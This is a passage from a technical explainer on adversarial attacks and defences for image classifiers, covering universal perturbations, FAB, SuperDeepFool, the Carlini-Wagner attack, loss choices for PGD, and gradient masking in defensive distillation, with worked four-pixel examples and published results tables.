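Suppose the set contains the grey image from the four-pixel example and a second image, (0.6, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), which has a margin of 1.4 over B. Ignoring the overshoot, DeepFool's change for the grey image has length 0.167 and lowers the second image's margin to 0.4. Running DeepFool again adds 0.067 in the same direction, so the pattern has length 0.233 and brings both images at least to the boundary. If the limit is 0.2, the projection shortens the pattern to that length, and it fools only the grey image. The pattern can't fool an image that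 already has label B, because it pushes every image towards B.

The ImageNet experiments used 10,000 training images to build each pattern and all 50,000 validation images to test it. The L-infinity limit was 10 grey levels out of 255, and the L2 limit was about 4 per cent of an average image's length. The last column gives the range of fooling rates when the L-infinity pattern for one network attacked the other five:

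| Network | L2 pattern | L-infinity pattern | L-infinity pattern on other networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 85.6% | 93.3% | 39.9–74.0% |
| VGG-F | 87.0% | 93.7% | 42.1–71.8% |
| VGG-16 | 90.3% | 78.3% | 55.8–73.1% |
| VGG-19 | 84.5% | 77.8% | 53.6–73.5% |
| GoogLeNet | 82.0% | 78.9% | 39.2–46.2% |
| ResNet-152 | 88.5% | 84.0% | 45.5–50.5% |

Patterns transferred best between VGG-16 and VGG-19 and between CaffeNet and VGG-F. Even the weakest transfer changed the labels of 39 per cent of the images, and an attacker would not need access to the target network to achieve this. The algorithm also needs few images. A pattern built from 500, or one for every two classes, fooled GoogLeNet on more than 30 per cent of the validation set.

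As in the four-pixel example, a pattern tends to push images towards particular classes. GoogLeNet gave most altered images one of a few "dominant" labels, although the algorithm has no target class. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggest that these labels occupy large regions of image space.

On CaffeNet, random patterns with the same L2 length as the universal perturbation fooled only 10 per cent of images, so size alone doesn't explain the high fooling rates. To explain them, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed the smallest change that would alter the classification of each of many images, and found that most of these changes lay close to a small set of shared directions. A random combination of the 100 most important directions fooled nearly 38 per cent of new images. Class boundaries near different images thus tend to face similar directions, so a change that crosses one has a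 good chance of crossing others.

Training on universal patterns helped only a little. After five epochs of training on a mixture of ordinary images and images with one of ten patterns added, the fooling rate of a new pattern on VGG-F fell from 93.7 to 76.2 per cent. After another round with fresh patterns, the rate was 80.0 per cent.

### Universal patterns from the training cost

The shared-directions explanation of universal perturbations doesn't depend on DeepFool. The smallest change that alters an image's classification points along a difference of Jacobian rows, and the cost gradient is a weighted sum of such differences. If these differences are similar across images, averaging cost gradients over many images should also produce a universal perturbation.

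Universal perturbations can be computed without comparing rows of the Jacobian, and later methods do so using the gradient of the training cost. *Playing the Game of Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2018) contrasts DeepFool, which makes the classifier switch classes, with its own method, which maximises the average training cost by projected gradient ascent. *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* (2021) builds targeted patterns by running projected gradient descent (PGD) on the ordinary cross-entropy, with the desired label in place of the true one.

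The cost-based method needs a correction because images that the pattern already fools contribute more to the average gradient than images it has yet to fool. The margin directions in an image's cost gradient have weights that sum to 1 − p_y. This sum is 0.001 for an image that the network classifies correctly with probability 0.999, and 0.99 once the pattern has lowered that probability to 0.01. *Enhancing Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation through Gradient Aggregation* (2023) describes the common remedy of capping each image's cost at a threshold β. Above the threshold the gradient is zero, so the image drops out of the average. The DeepFool algorithm gets a similar effect by skipping images whose label has already changed.

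*Universal Adversarial Training* (2018) reports that gradient ascent on a capped cost generates patterns much faster than earlier methods. This is plausible, since each update takes one backward pass per image, while DeepFool takes one per class at every step. The speed also makes a stronger defence practical, in which the software updates the pattern and the network's weights together throughout training instead of preparing a pool of patterns in advance. The paper reports that this adds almost no computation if both updates happen simultaneously.

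### FAB

DeepFool stops at the first wrong label it finds and never tries to shorten the change. Each step starts from the current image, so nothing draws the search back towards the original. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, address both problems with an attack they call FAB. At each iteration it does the following:

1. Find the nearest boundary by DeepFool's formula.
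2. Project both the current image and the original image onto that boundary, keeping every pixel within its permitted range.
3. Move to a weighted average of the two projections, going slightly past the boundary.
4. If the label is wrong, store the image if it is the closest so far, then move 10 per cent of the way back to the original and continue.

The weight on the original's projection grows as the current image gets further from the boundary, up to a maximum of 0.1 on MNIST and CIFAR-10. After the last iteration, FAB searches the line between its best image and the original for a closer adversarial image. It can also restart from random points. DeepFool clips pixels only after its projection, and the clipping may move the image off the boundary again.

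Croce and Hein compared the attacks at five limits on nine networks, three for each of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with fewer classes. The table gives the average accuracy that remained, so lower numbers mean stronger attacks. PGD and FAB used 100 restarts on the smaller images and 10 on the larger ones:

| Data and norm | DeepFool | PGD | FAB |
|---|---|---|---|
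| MNIST and CIFAR-10, L-infinity | 58.8% | 46.1% | 45.5% |
| MNIST and CIFAR-10, L2 | 56.1% | 44.9% | 35.6% |
| Restricted ImageNet, L-infinity | 35.6% | 26.9% | 27.8% |
| Restricted ImageNet, L2 | 45.7% | 31.8% | 33.2% |

FAB clearly improves on DeepFool, but its advantage over PGD depends on the data and the norm. It was also faster than PGD at testing several perturbation limits. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, PGD took 31,900 seconds to test five limits, and FAB took 12,093. Croce and Hein acknowledge that PGD could save time by skipping images it had already fooled at a smaller limit.

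Using logit differences helps most clearly when a network's logits are very large. If we multiply every weight in the four-pixel example by 1,000, the margin over B becomes 1,000 and the length of its gradient becomes 6,000, so the distance is still 1/6. However, the computer now rounds the softmax probability of A to 1, so the computed cost gradient is exactly zero. FAB and DeepFool would take the same steps as before, but PGD on the training cost would have no gradient from which to compute a step.

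Croce and Hein found that PGD on the cross-entropy failed against a CIFAR-10 network from a defence that used a different training cost. With a limit of 8/255, PGD left the network's accuracy at 90.2 per cent, while FAB lowered it to 0.3 per cent. Dividing the logits by a million before running PGD lowered the accuracy to 12.9 per cent, and a larger step size lowered it to 2.5 per cent. The cost gradient had failed because of the scale of the logits, which has no effect on the labels.

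FAB keeps DeepFool's main weakness, the need for a full Jacobian. Croce and Hein count one backward pass per iteration, but that pass computes a row for every class, which they acknowledge takes too much time and memory on ImageNet. Their alternative fixes one rival class for each run and computes only the gradient of the difference between that class's logit and the current class's. The computation then doesn't grow with the number of classes, and any wrong label still counts as a success. Trying the nine or ten most likely rivals in turn nearly always gave better results than the full version on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, though not on MNIST. This version later became part of AutoAttack, a standard test suite.

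### SuperDeepFool

The shortest change must end on the boundary and be perpendicular to it. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues found that DeepFool's changes often met neither condition. On a CIFAR-10 network, they could shrink the changes to about 90 per cent of their original length before the fooling rate dropped sharply, so the changes were longer than necessary. The cosine of the angle between each change and the perpendicular, which is 1 when the two align, averaged 0.89 on a small LeNet but only 0.14 on the deeper ResNet-18. Each DeepFool step is perpendicular to a flat approximation of the boundary computed at a different point, so the sum of the steps need not be perpendicular to the real boundary.

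SuperDeepFool adds one correction. It runs DeepFool until the label changes, giving an image x′, and computes w, the new class's logit gradient minus the original class's, at x′. It then keeps only the part of the change that lies along w:

x_new = x + [(x′ − x) · w / ‖w‖²] w,

where x is the original image. If x_new has the original label again, DeepFool continues from there, and the attack repeats the correction until the corrected image has a wrong label. In the four-pixel example the correction does nothing, because DeepFool's change is already parallel to w. On ResNet-18 it raised the average cosine from 0.14 to 0.72.

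The table gives the median L2 length of the changes, with the number of gradient computations in brackets. ALMA is another minimum-norm attack, which adjusts the balance between the size of the change and misclassification as it runs:

| Network | DeepFool | FAB | ALMA | SuperDeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, undefended | 0.26 (14) | 0.11 (100) | 0.10 (100) | 0.09 (25) |
| ImageNet, undefended | 0.31 (23) | 0.10 (900) | 0.10 (100) | 0.09 (37) |
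| ImageNet, adversarially trained | 1.36 (34) | 0.81 (900) | 0.85 (100) | 0.80 (49) |
| MNIST, robustly trained | 5.31 (43) | 3.34 (10,000) | 1.26 (1,000) | 1.37 (52) |

On the adversarially trained ImageNet network, SuperDeepFool's changes were barely shorter than FAB's, but it needed far fewer gradients. On MNIST, ALMA found shorter changes than SuperDeepFool but used about 20 times as many gradients. DeepFool's changes were 1.7 to 3.9 times as long as SuperDeepFool's, so a tester who relied on DeepFool would have overestimated the robustness of all four networks.

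### Recent minimum-change attacks

*MiniFool* (2025) adapts the search for small adversarial changes for use on physics data, where each value has a known measurement uncertainty. It uses a numerical minimiser to look for the smallest change that moves the classifier's score towards a chosen target. A parameter s scales the uncertainties, so a tester can raise it gradually and see how large the errors must be before the classification changes. The method takes more computation than many other attacks. If the uncertainties are unknown, s still allows relative comparisons but has no statistical meaning.

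Scionis and colleagues combine existing minimum-norm attacks. For each image, they keep the smallest change found by any attack in a large pool and use its size as the reference for judging the attacks. Running the whole pool takes too long for routine tests, so they build smaller ensembles from it. A greedy algorithm starts with no attacks and repeatedly gives more forward and backward passes to whichever attack most reduces the ensemble's gap to the reference per extra pass. Some attacks receive only 100 to 200 passes because running them longer seldom helps.

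They tested the ensembles on 13 defences that they had kept out of this selection. Under L2, an ensemble with 4,000 passes did at least as well as AutoAttack, which used up to 7,566, on 12 of the defences. Under L1, the ensembles did at least as well as AutoAttack on 8 defences with 4,000 passes and on all 13 with 12,000. Under L-infinity, they did so on at most 10.

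## The Carlini-Wagner attack

The Carlini-Wagner attack also searches for the smallest change that alters the label, but it aims for a chosen label and runs gradient descent on a cost. Carlini and Wagner built this cost from the logits in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, whereas L-BFGS and FGSM use the training cost. The gradient of their cost is a difference between two rows of the Jacobian, so the attack belongs with the Jacobian methods.

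### A cost written by the attacker

For an image x and a target class t, the L2 version of the attack looks for the change δ that solves

minimise ‖δ‖² + c · f(x + δ), with every pixel of x + δ between 0 and 1.

The function f is max(z_m − z_t, −κ), where z_m is the highest logit among the classes other than t. While f is above −κ, its gradient is ∇z_m − ∇z_t. Once z_t exceeds z_m by at least κ, f is constant, and only the distance term contributes to the gradient. The constant c multiplies f here, whereas in L-BFGS it multiplied the size of the change, so a larger c favours reaching the target class over keeping the change small.

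In the four-pixel example with target B and κ = 0, f starts at 1 and falls fastest along (−4, 4, −2, 0). A change of length s in that direction adds s² to the objective and subtracts 6cs. If c is below 1/18, the best length is 3c, which is too short to reach the boundary. For larger c, the best length is 1/6, because f stops falling at the boundary.

Cross-entropy is more sensitive to the choice of c. In the two-class version of the example, using −log p_B in place of f gives a length of 1/6 only when c is 1/9. With c = 1, the best length grows to 0.45, because the cross-entropy keeps falling as p_B rises past 1/2.

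The attacker can require that confidence through the parameter κ. Setting κ = 1 makes B lead by 1 and doubles the length of the change to 0.333. Images that one network misclassifies with high confidence are also more likely to fool other networks. Carlini and Wagner trained two MNIST networks on separate halves of the data and found that the share of adversarial images that transferred rose steadily with κ, reaching nearly 100 per cent at κ = 20.

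### Valid pixels and the search for c

To keep pixels between 0 and 1, the attack replaces each pixel of the altered image with

x′ = ½(tanh(w) + 1).

The function tanh always lies between −1 and 1, so any value of w gives a valid pixel, and the attacker can use an optimiser that doesn't support limits on its variables. Carlini and Wagner use Adam, a form of gradient descent that adapts its step sizes. By the chain rule, the derivative with respect to w is the pixel derivative multiplied by 2x′(1 − x′). This factor is 0.5 for a mid-grey pixel but only about 0.02 at x′ = 0.99, so the change of variables itself causes mild saturation.

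Carlini and Wagner compared the change of variables with two alternatives. Clipping the image after every step can interfere with optimisers that use information from earlier steps. Clipping inside the objective can leave a pixel stuck outside its range, where its derivative is zero. The change of variables isn't essential to the attack, because clipping after each step gave a similar average distortion. With the logit margin as f and random targets on MNIST, the average was 3.47 with the change of variables, 3.41 with clipping after each step and 4.11 with clipping inside the objective.

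The attack uses binary search to find the smallest c that still produces the target label. On MNIST the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1, while values above 1 always succeeded but gave larger changes. In 70 per cent of cases, the smallest successful c gave a change within 5 per cent of the best one found with any c, and in 98 per cent of cases it was within 30 per cent. Some changes are so small that rounding pixels to 256 levels can undo them, so Carlini and Wagner round the image before counting a success and, if necessary, adjust single pixels afterwards.

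This search produced much smaller changes than DeepFool's few steps. For the easiest target, the average L2 length was 1.36 on MNIST and 0.17 on CIFAR-10, compared with 2.11 and 0.85 for DeepFool. Both attacks follow differences between logit gradients, so the Carlini-Wagner attack owes its smaller changes to the longer optimisation. It was also typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier L2 attacks.

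### Seven objectives

Carlini and Wagner chose f by experiment. They tested seven objectives on 1,000 random MNIST cases, with 20 steps of binary search for c and 10,000 iterations of Adam for each value of c. The table gives the results for random targets with the change of variables. Softplus is log(1 + exp(u)), a smooth version of max(u, 0).

| Objective | What the attack lowers | Success | Average distortion |
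|---|---|---|---|
| f1 | cross-entropy for the target | 100% | 4.35 |
| f2 | highest other probability minus p_t, clipped at 0 | 44% | 3.22 |
| f3 | softplus of the same difference | 44% | 3.47 |
| f4 | 0.5 − p_t, clipped at 0 | 55% | 4.03 |
| f5 | a logarithmic function of p_t | 100% | 3.58 |
| f6 | highest other logit minus z_t, clipped at 0 | 100% | 3.47 |
| f7 | softplus of the same difference | 100% | 3.53 |

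The averages cover only successful attacks, which makes f2, f3 and f4 look better than they are. For the hardest target of each image, f2 succeeded only 18 per cent of the time, while f1 and f6 always succeeded, with distortions of 7.76 and 6.03.

Carlini and Wagner call cross-entropy the worst performer, but their results support this only among the objectives that never failed. Its disadvantage may also be smaller than it looks, because the distortions reported in this experiment may be squared L2 lengths. For f6, the logit margin, they are 1.94, 3.47 and 6.03 with easy, random and hard targets. These are close to the squares of 1.36, 1.76 and 2.60, the average L2 lengths reported elsewhere for the attack on MNIST. If the distortions are squared lengths, cross-entropy needed changes about 12 per cent longer than the logit margin did with random targets, not 25 per cent.

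The printed formula for f1 has the wrong sign, and the one for f5 takes the logarithm of a negative number. Whatever the exact form of f5, it depends only on p_t, as do f1 and f4. Their gradients therefore all lie along the gradient of p_t and can differ only in length and sign. Yet f4 succeeded 55 per cent of the time, while f1 and f5 always succeeded. The difference lies in how large each gradient is relative to that of the distance term.

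### How the length of the gradient changes

Carlini and Wagner explain the results in the same way. A fixed c works only if f and the distance term stay in balance throughout the search. At the original image, p_t and its gradient are tiny, so the attacker needs a huge c to change the image at all. For f4, the average c was about a million. As the image approaches the target class, the gradient grows exponentially, so the same c becomes far too large and the distance term has almost no effect on the search.

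The four-pixel example shows the effect if we multiply every weight by 10. The logits become 30, 20 and 10, so the network is almost certain of A. The table gives gradient lengths as the image moves towards B along (−4, 4, −2, 0):

| Derivative of | A leads by 10 | A and B tied | B leads by 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| probability p_B | 0.003 | 15 | 0.003 |
| targeted cross-entropy, −log p_B | 60 | 30 | 0.003 |
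| training cost, −log p_A | 0.003 | 30 | 60 |
| logit margin, z_A − z_B | 60 | 60 | 60 |

The gradient of p_B grows more than 5,000-fold before the label changes, which fits the explanation for f4. Carlini and Wagner say that the argument for cross-entropy is similar, but the gradient of −log p_B is already 60 at the start, because differentiating the logarithm divides the gradient of p_B by p_B, which is tiny there. The gradient of −log p_B then halves on the way to the boundary, so an attacker who sets c high enough to reach the boundary will take somewhat greedy early steps. This could explain a modest disadvantage, but not the failures of f2, f3 and f4.

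The logit margin keeps the same gradient throughout, which helped this attack defeat defensive distillation.

### Confidence and the targeted cross-entropy

Ozbulak, Gasparyan and colleagues (2020), in *Perturbation Analysis of Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks*, worked out how the targeted cross-entropy behaves in general. They start from the identity derived earlier, with the target t in place of the true class:

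∇(−log p_t) = Σ_(k≠t) p_k (∇z_k − ∇z_t).

They then divide the attack into three stages:

- Some other class r has a probability of at least 0.9. Nearly all the weight falls on r, and the gradient is approximately ∇z_r − ∇z_t.
- No class reaches 0.9. The gradient mixes several differences, with weights that sum to less than 1.
- The target has a probability of at least 0.9. All the weights are small, and the gradient tends to zero.

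In the first stage, the cross-entropy gradient is therefore almost the same as the gradient of Carlini and Wagner's margin. The two gradients differ in the last stage, where the margin's gradient can keep increasing the target's lead. Ozbulak and colleagues present these limiting results as holding throughout each stage, but the results become exact only as the leading probability approaches 1. For example, when p_t is 0.9, the weights still sum to 0.1.

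Taking the sign of the gradient restores the step length, but this stops working once the computed gradient rounds to zero. In a two-dimensional toy problem, Ozbulak and colleagues found that using the sign enlarged the part of the target class region where the attack could still move, but a zone at the centre of the region had no gradient.

The analysis covers targeted attacks, in which saturation comes at the end and only limits how confident the final mistake can be. In an untargeted attack on the training cost, saturation comes at the start and can prevent the attack from beginning.

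### Iterations and perturbation on ImageNet

Ozbulak and colleagues tested four directions against a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, with 1,000 adversarial images for each. The directions were the gradient of the targeted cross-entropy, the signs of that gradient, the gradient of the target's logit alone, and a combination of the gradients of the target's logit and the logit of the closest competing class, with κ = 20.

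In one experiment, they multiplied every gradient by the same constant. In the other, they rescaled each step so that the absolute changes to all pixel values summed to 5. The table gives the average number of iterations before the network assigned the target label:

| Direction | Same multiplier | Same step size |
|---|---|---|
| targeted cross-entropy | 114 | 55 |
| signs of the targeted cross-entropy | 80 | 116 |
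| target's logit | 134 | 80 |
| target's and rival's logits | 126 | 95 |

Using only the signs of the derivatives looks fastest in the first experiment because every pixel moves by the full multiplier, however small its derivative. When all steps have the same L1 norm, this method becomes the slowest, and Ozbulak and colleagues conclude that the supposedly fast method is the least effective. But matching L1 norms puts the sign method at a disadvantage, and its changes were much smaller in the L-infinity norm.

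Cross-entropy needed the fewest equal-sized steps and the smallest total L2 change. It makes sense that it did better than the target's logit alone, which does not account for the current class. In the four-pixel example, following the logit of B alone reaches the boundary at an L2 distance of 0.25, compared with 0.167 for either the targeted cross-entropy or the margin. Cross-entropy's advantage over the combined logits is more surprising, since by the theorem the two directions are nearly equal at the start. Ozbulak and colleagues adjusted the weights on the two logits to hold the target's lead at 20, so they did not always follow the plain difference, which may explain part of the gap.

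The choice of objective had little effect on speed. Running 250 iterations took 4.05 to 4.30 seconds in the first experiment and 5.6 to 5.8 seconds in the second. Ozbulak and colleagues therefore attribute the Carlini-Wagner attack's slowness to its extensive search rather than its objective.

They also trained networks to distinguish altered images from originals, using 50,000 adversarial images of each kind. When the training set included all four kinds, a detector based on ResNet-18 caught 83 per cent of the cross-entropy images and 84 per cent of those made with both logits. It caught 97 per cent of the sign images and 95 per cent of those made with the target's logit alone. Detectors based on AlexNet and the larger networks showed the same pairing. Judged by these detection rates, perturbations made using the cost resembled ones made using the outputs. The images were made in advance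 against a different network, so the results don't show that the detectors would stop an attacker who knew about them.

### Projected gradient descent on a margin

PGD can use Carlini and Wagner's margin without the rest of their attack. It then increases the highest wrong logit minus z_y instead of the training cost, with the same sign steps and projections as before. *Fast and Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with Minimum-Margin Attack* (2022) supports this change, arguing that to establish whether any permitted image fools the network, an attacker should look for the one with the lowest margin of the true class.

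The training cost can be higher for a correctly classified image than for a misclassified one. If the true class has a probability of 0.40 and two rivals have 0.30 each, the cost is 0.92 and the predicted label is correct. If the true class has 0.48 and one rival has 0.51, the cost is 0.73 and the predicted label is wrong.

The margin-lowering direction and the cost gradient often differ little. In the original four-pixel example, the margin-lowering direction is (−4, 4, −2, 0), and its cosine with the cost gradient is 0.98 because B is much more probable than C. The two differ more when several wrong classes are about equally likely. At the image (0.4, 0.3, 0.4, 0.65), where C is slightly ahead of B, the cosine falls to 0.83. Moving in the margin-lowering direction darkens pixel 2, which favours C, while following the cost gradient brightens it. Yet a straight line along the cost gradient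 reaches a wrong label slightly sooner, at a distance of 0.227 compared with 0.236 for the margin-lowering direction, because B's boundary is closer, as DeepFool's formula showed.

An attacker can avoid this problem by trying each rival class in turn. Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019) do this in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* with MultiTargeted, a method that follows a different logit difference at each restart. They proved that it finds the best attack on a linear classifier if the permitted region is convex and there is at least one restart for every wrong class. Ordinary PGD may climb towards a rival that can't overtake the true class within the limit. In a million trials on random linear classifiers with three classes, ordinary PGD with two restarts per input succeeded on 96.16 per cent of the inputs for which a successful attack existed.

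The proof doesn't extend to deep networks, but MultiTargeted lowered the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network to 44.03 per cent, compared with 45.8 per cent under their own strongest PGD attack. On their MNIST network, ordinary PGD with a better optimiser and step sizes was just as effective. It lowered accuracy to 88.21 per cent, compared with 88.36 per cent for MultiTargeted.

Gowal and colleagues found that cross-entropy and the margin work about equally well for most networks, though the margin is sometimes slightly better. Croce and Hein found a larger difference on networks trained to resist L-infinity attacks, where the best general setting of PGD left an average accuracy of 54.84 per cent with cross-entropy and 50.42 per cent with the margin. They found little difference on networks trained to resist L2 attacks.

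*Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) also found that the margin was the most reliable single loss on average, although cross-entropy did better on some networks. Using the two losses at different stages of one run was always stronger than using either alone.

### Before or after the softmax?

Ozbulak and colleagues sort attacks into those that use cross-entropy and those that use logits. This puts the Carlini-Wagner attack with the output methods even though it minimises a cost. It also suggests a different way to divide attacks, by whether they differentiate quantities before or after the softmax. The two divisions disagree about objectives built from probabilities:

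| Quantity | Cost or outputs | Softmax | Gradient vanishes when the network is confident in |
|---|---|---|---|
| training cost | cost | after | the true class |
| targeted cross-entropy | cost | after | the target |
| difference between two probabilities | outputs | after | either class |
| difference between two logits | outputs | before | neither class |

Dividing the objectives by whether they use values from before or after the softmax is a better way to predict saturation. This separates f2 from f6, which are both differences between outputs but succeeded 44 and 100 per cent of the time, respectively. It doesn't separate f1 from f2, because it ignores the logarithm that keeps f1, the targeted cross-entropy, from saturating at the start of an attack.

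It also doesn't predict which attack is stronger on a network that isn't saturated. In *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024) ran PGD on the difference between the highest wrong-class probability and p_y, which is the untargeted counterpart of f2. They report that it consistently outperformed other individual attacks, including those on the logit margin, against 29 adversarially trained networks. The reversal is probably because PGD takes sign steps and has no distance term to outweigh a short gradient, and because adversarially trained networks tend to be less confident.

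The two kinds of method are also not sharply separated. Xie and colleagues point out that the logit margin z_B − z_A equals log p_B − log p_A, a combination of two cross-entropies, because the softmax's denominator cancels. In the table of gradient lengths, the rows for −log p_B and −log p_A therefore add up to 60 in every column. The gradient of the probability difference combines the same two cross-entropy gradients, but weights each by the probability of its class.

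Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating Top-k White-Box and Transferable Black-box Attack*, connect the objectives through a temperature T, by which they divide the logits before the softmax. At a low temperature, the most probable wrong class takes almost all the weight among the wrong classes, and the cross-entropy gradient points in nearly the same direction as the margin gradient. At a high temperature, all wrong classes count equally. In the four-pixel example, the cosine between the two gradients is 0.997 at T = ½, 0.98 at T = 1 and about 0.91 when T is very large. Only the directions match at low temperatures, because dividing the logits by a small T also saturates the softmax.

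The best temperature depends on the attacker's goal. Zhang and colleagues attacked a ResNet-50 with 1,000 classes using the margin, ordinary cross-entropy and their own objective, which corresponds to a very high temperature. All three fooled the network on every image, but the true class fell to an average rank of 391 with the margin, 753 with cross-entropy and 1,000, the lowest possible, with their objective. The three therefore work equally well for an attacker who needs only a wrong label, but one who wants to keep the true class out of the network's top hundred guesses should give weight to every rival class.

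## Defences that flatten or penalise gradients

Changing the temperature only rescales the logits, but this can determine whether an attack works. When we multiplied the weights of the four-pixel example by 1,000 to compare FAB with PGD, the computed cost gradient became zero. A factor of 200 is enough to cause this. The logits of the grey image become 600, 400 and 200, and the softmax gives B a probability of exp(−200), or about 10^−87. Single precision, the number format that neural networks commonly use, has no positive number below about 10^−45, so the computer stores the three probabilities as 1, 0 and 0. The computed cost gradient is then zero, and FGSM leaves the image unchanged.

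If DeepFool uses the logits, it takes the same step as before because the boundary is still 1/6 away. Researchers call this gradient masking. The classifier looks robust because the attacker's gradient is useless, but adversarial images still exist nearby.

The derivatives of the probabilities are zero too, but the targeted cost −log p_B still has the gradient (800, −800, 400, 0). To get this gradient, the software has to compute log p_B directly from the logits, as 400 − 600 = −200, because taking the logarithm of a probability already rounded to zero gives minus infinity.

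More precise arithmetic may not make FGSM work either. Double precision can represent 10^−87, but it still rounds the probability of A to 1. Software usually computes the derivative of the cost with respect to the true class's logit as that probability minus 1, which here gives 0 instead of a tiny negative number. The terms that should darken pixels 1 and 3 then disappear, and the signs of the gradient are (+, +, 0, +) instead of (−, +, −, +). Brightening pixels 1 and 2 by the same amount raises the logits of A and B equally, so FGSM never changes the label, even though it changes the image.

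### Defensive distillation

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a defence that turned out to enlarge the logits in much this way. Distillation was originally a method for training a small network to imitate the probabilities of a large one. The defensive version uses the same architecture twice:

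1. Train a network with its logits divided by a temperature T before the softmax.
2. Record the probabilities it assigns to each training image.
3. Train a second network at the same temperature, with these probabilities as its labels.
4. Use the second network with T = 1.

The recorded probabilities carry more information than a plain label. An untidy 7 might get a probability of 0.6 for 7 and 0.4 for 1, so the second network doesn't have to learn to be certain about it. Papernot and colleagues expected this to produce a smoother classifier. They also derived the gradient of a probability at temperature T:

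∇p_i = (p_i / T) Σ_k p_k (∇z_i − ∇z_k).

If the logits stay the same, raising the softmax temperature T makes every entry of the network's input-output Jacobian smaller. Papernot et al. expected the network to keep its low sensitivity after T returned to 1, but acknowledged that this needed further analysis.

They tested the defence with JSMA, attacking 100 images from each dataset once for each of the nine wrong labels and changing at most 112 values. The table gives the attack's success rate at several training temperatures:

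| Training temperature | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| no distillation | 95.89% | 87.89% |
| 1 | 91.00% | 92.78% |
| 5 | 24.67% | 67.00% |
| 10 | 6.78% | 47.56% |
| 20 | 1.34% | 18.23% |
| 100 | 0.45% | 5.11% |

Accuracy on unaltered images changed by less than 1.4 percentage points at every temperature. On MNIST, the average share of pixels that the attacker needed to change rose from 1.55 to 14.08 per cent. The limit of 112 pixels is 14.29 per cent of an MNIST image, so the second figure probably comes mostly from attempts that reached the limit.

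Papernot and colleagues also measured the gradients on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. The average size of the gradient entries was below 10^−40 for 8 images without distillation, and for 7,908 images with distillation at a training temperature of 100. They interpreted this as a reduction in the network's sensitivity by a factor of up to 10^30. But they computed in single precision, which starts to lose accuracy below about 10^−38. Gradients this small suggest that the softmax has saturated, but they don't measure the distance to the nearest class boundary.

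Defensive distillation also seemed to work against attacks that use the cost gradient. Papernot and McDaniel (2016) reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that it stopped FGSM.

### Which layer did JSMA differentiate?

Carlini and Wagner gave a different explanation in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2016). A network trained with its logits divided by T can still reach confident probabilities if it learns logits about T times larger. The logits stay that large when T returns to 1. On MNIST, the sum of the logits' absolute values averaged 5.8 for an ordinary network and 482 for one distilled at T = 100.

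The argument from the Jacobian fails because logits that are T times larger also have gradients T times larger, which cancels the division by T in the formula. A distilled network is therefore as sensitive as an ordinary one at its training temperature, and its softmax saturates at T = 1. The classifier with logits of 600, 400 and 200 behaves the same way, and dividing its logits by 200 restores the original probabilities and cost gradient.

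Saturation explains why FGSM failed, but not why JSMA did, because the published form of JSMA differentiates the logits. Carlini and Wagner attribute JSMA's failure to its equal treatment of all the classes other than the target, a flaw that they say larger logits magnify. But a uniform change of scale can't be the cause, because multiplying all the logits by 200 multiplies every JSMA score by 200² and leaves the ranking of the pixels unchanged. In the enlarged four-pixel example with target B, the logit version still brightens pixel 2, and the label still changes.

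A simpler explanation appears in a footnote to the same paper: Papernot and colleagues had told Carlini and Wagner that they used the softmax output when they attacked distilled networks. When the softmax saturates, the derivatives of the probabilities vanish, so every pixel gets a score of zero or close to it. Carlini and Wagner write that this doesn't affect their results, but it does affect how to read the original ones. The fall in JSMA's success rate to 0.45 per cent applies to attacks on the probabilities and doesn't show that differentiating the logits would have failed. The logit version might still have performed poorly, since distillation need not enlarge all the logits by the same factor.

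To attack a distilled network, Carlini and Wagner divided its logits by T and then differentiated the probabilities. They also changed one pixel at a time, choosing the one with the largest value of

2 ∂p_t/∂x_i − Σ_k ∂p_k/∂x_i,

where t is the target. At T = 100, the attack reached the target label on 96.4 per cent of attempts and changed 36.4 pixels on average. Against an ordinary network, it succeeded 86 per cent of the time and changed 45 pixels. They warn that this comparison isn't entirely fair, because they had adapted the attack to distilled networks.

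The modified JSMA that broke defensive distillation first corrects the scale of the logits. The sum in its formula is always zero, so it ranks pixels by ∂p_t/∂x_i, as the probability version of JSMA does. It therefore follows the gradient of a targeted cost.

Other attacks on distilled networks succeeded without that correction. Carlini and Wagner's later attacks on the logit margin, in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, succeeded every time on both distilled and ordinary networks. *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn* reports that the targeted version of FGSM, a much simpler attack, also gets past distillation. The four-pixel example suggests that this happens because saturation removes the gradient of the cost for the true class but not for another class. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* notes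 that one can regard distillation as gradient masking, and that Papernot and colleagues later extended the method to address numerical instabilities.

### Saturated hidden layers

Nayebi and Ganguli (2017), in *Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*, tried to saturate the whole network, whereas distillation saturates only the softmax. They took the idea from the branches of biological neurons, many parts of which behave like switches that are well below or well above their threshold, so a small disturbance has little effect on them.

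They added a penalty to the training cost that pushes the input of every neuron towards the flat part of its activation function. For a sigmoid, the flat parts are where the output is close to 0 or 1. For a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which returns its input if positive and 0 otherwise, the flat part is the negative side. They increased the weight of the penalty gradually during training. The table gives accuracy on unaltered MNIST images, followed by accuracy under FGSM with ε = 0.25:

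| Training | Sigmoid network | ReLU network | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 97.6%, 0% | 98.1%, 0.4% | 99.4%, 5.6% |
| on FGSM images | 92.3%, 81.7% | 92.3%, 91.0% | 99.3%, 83.8% |
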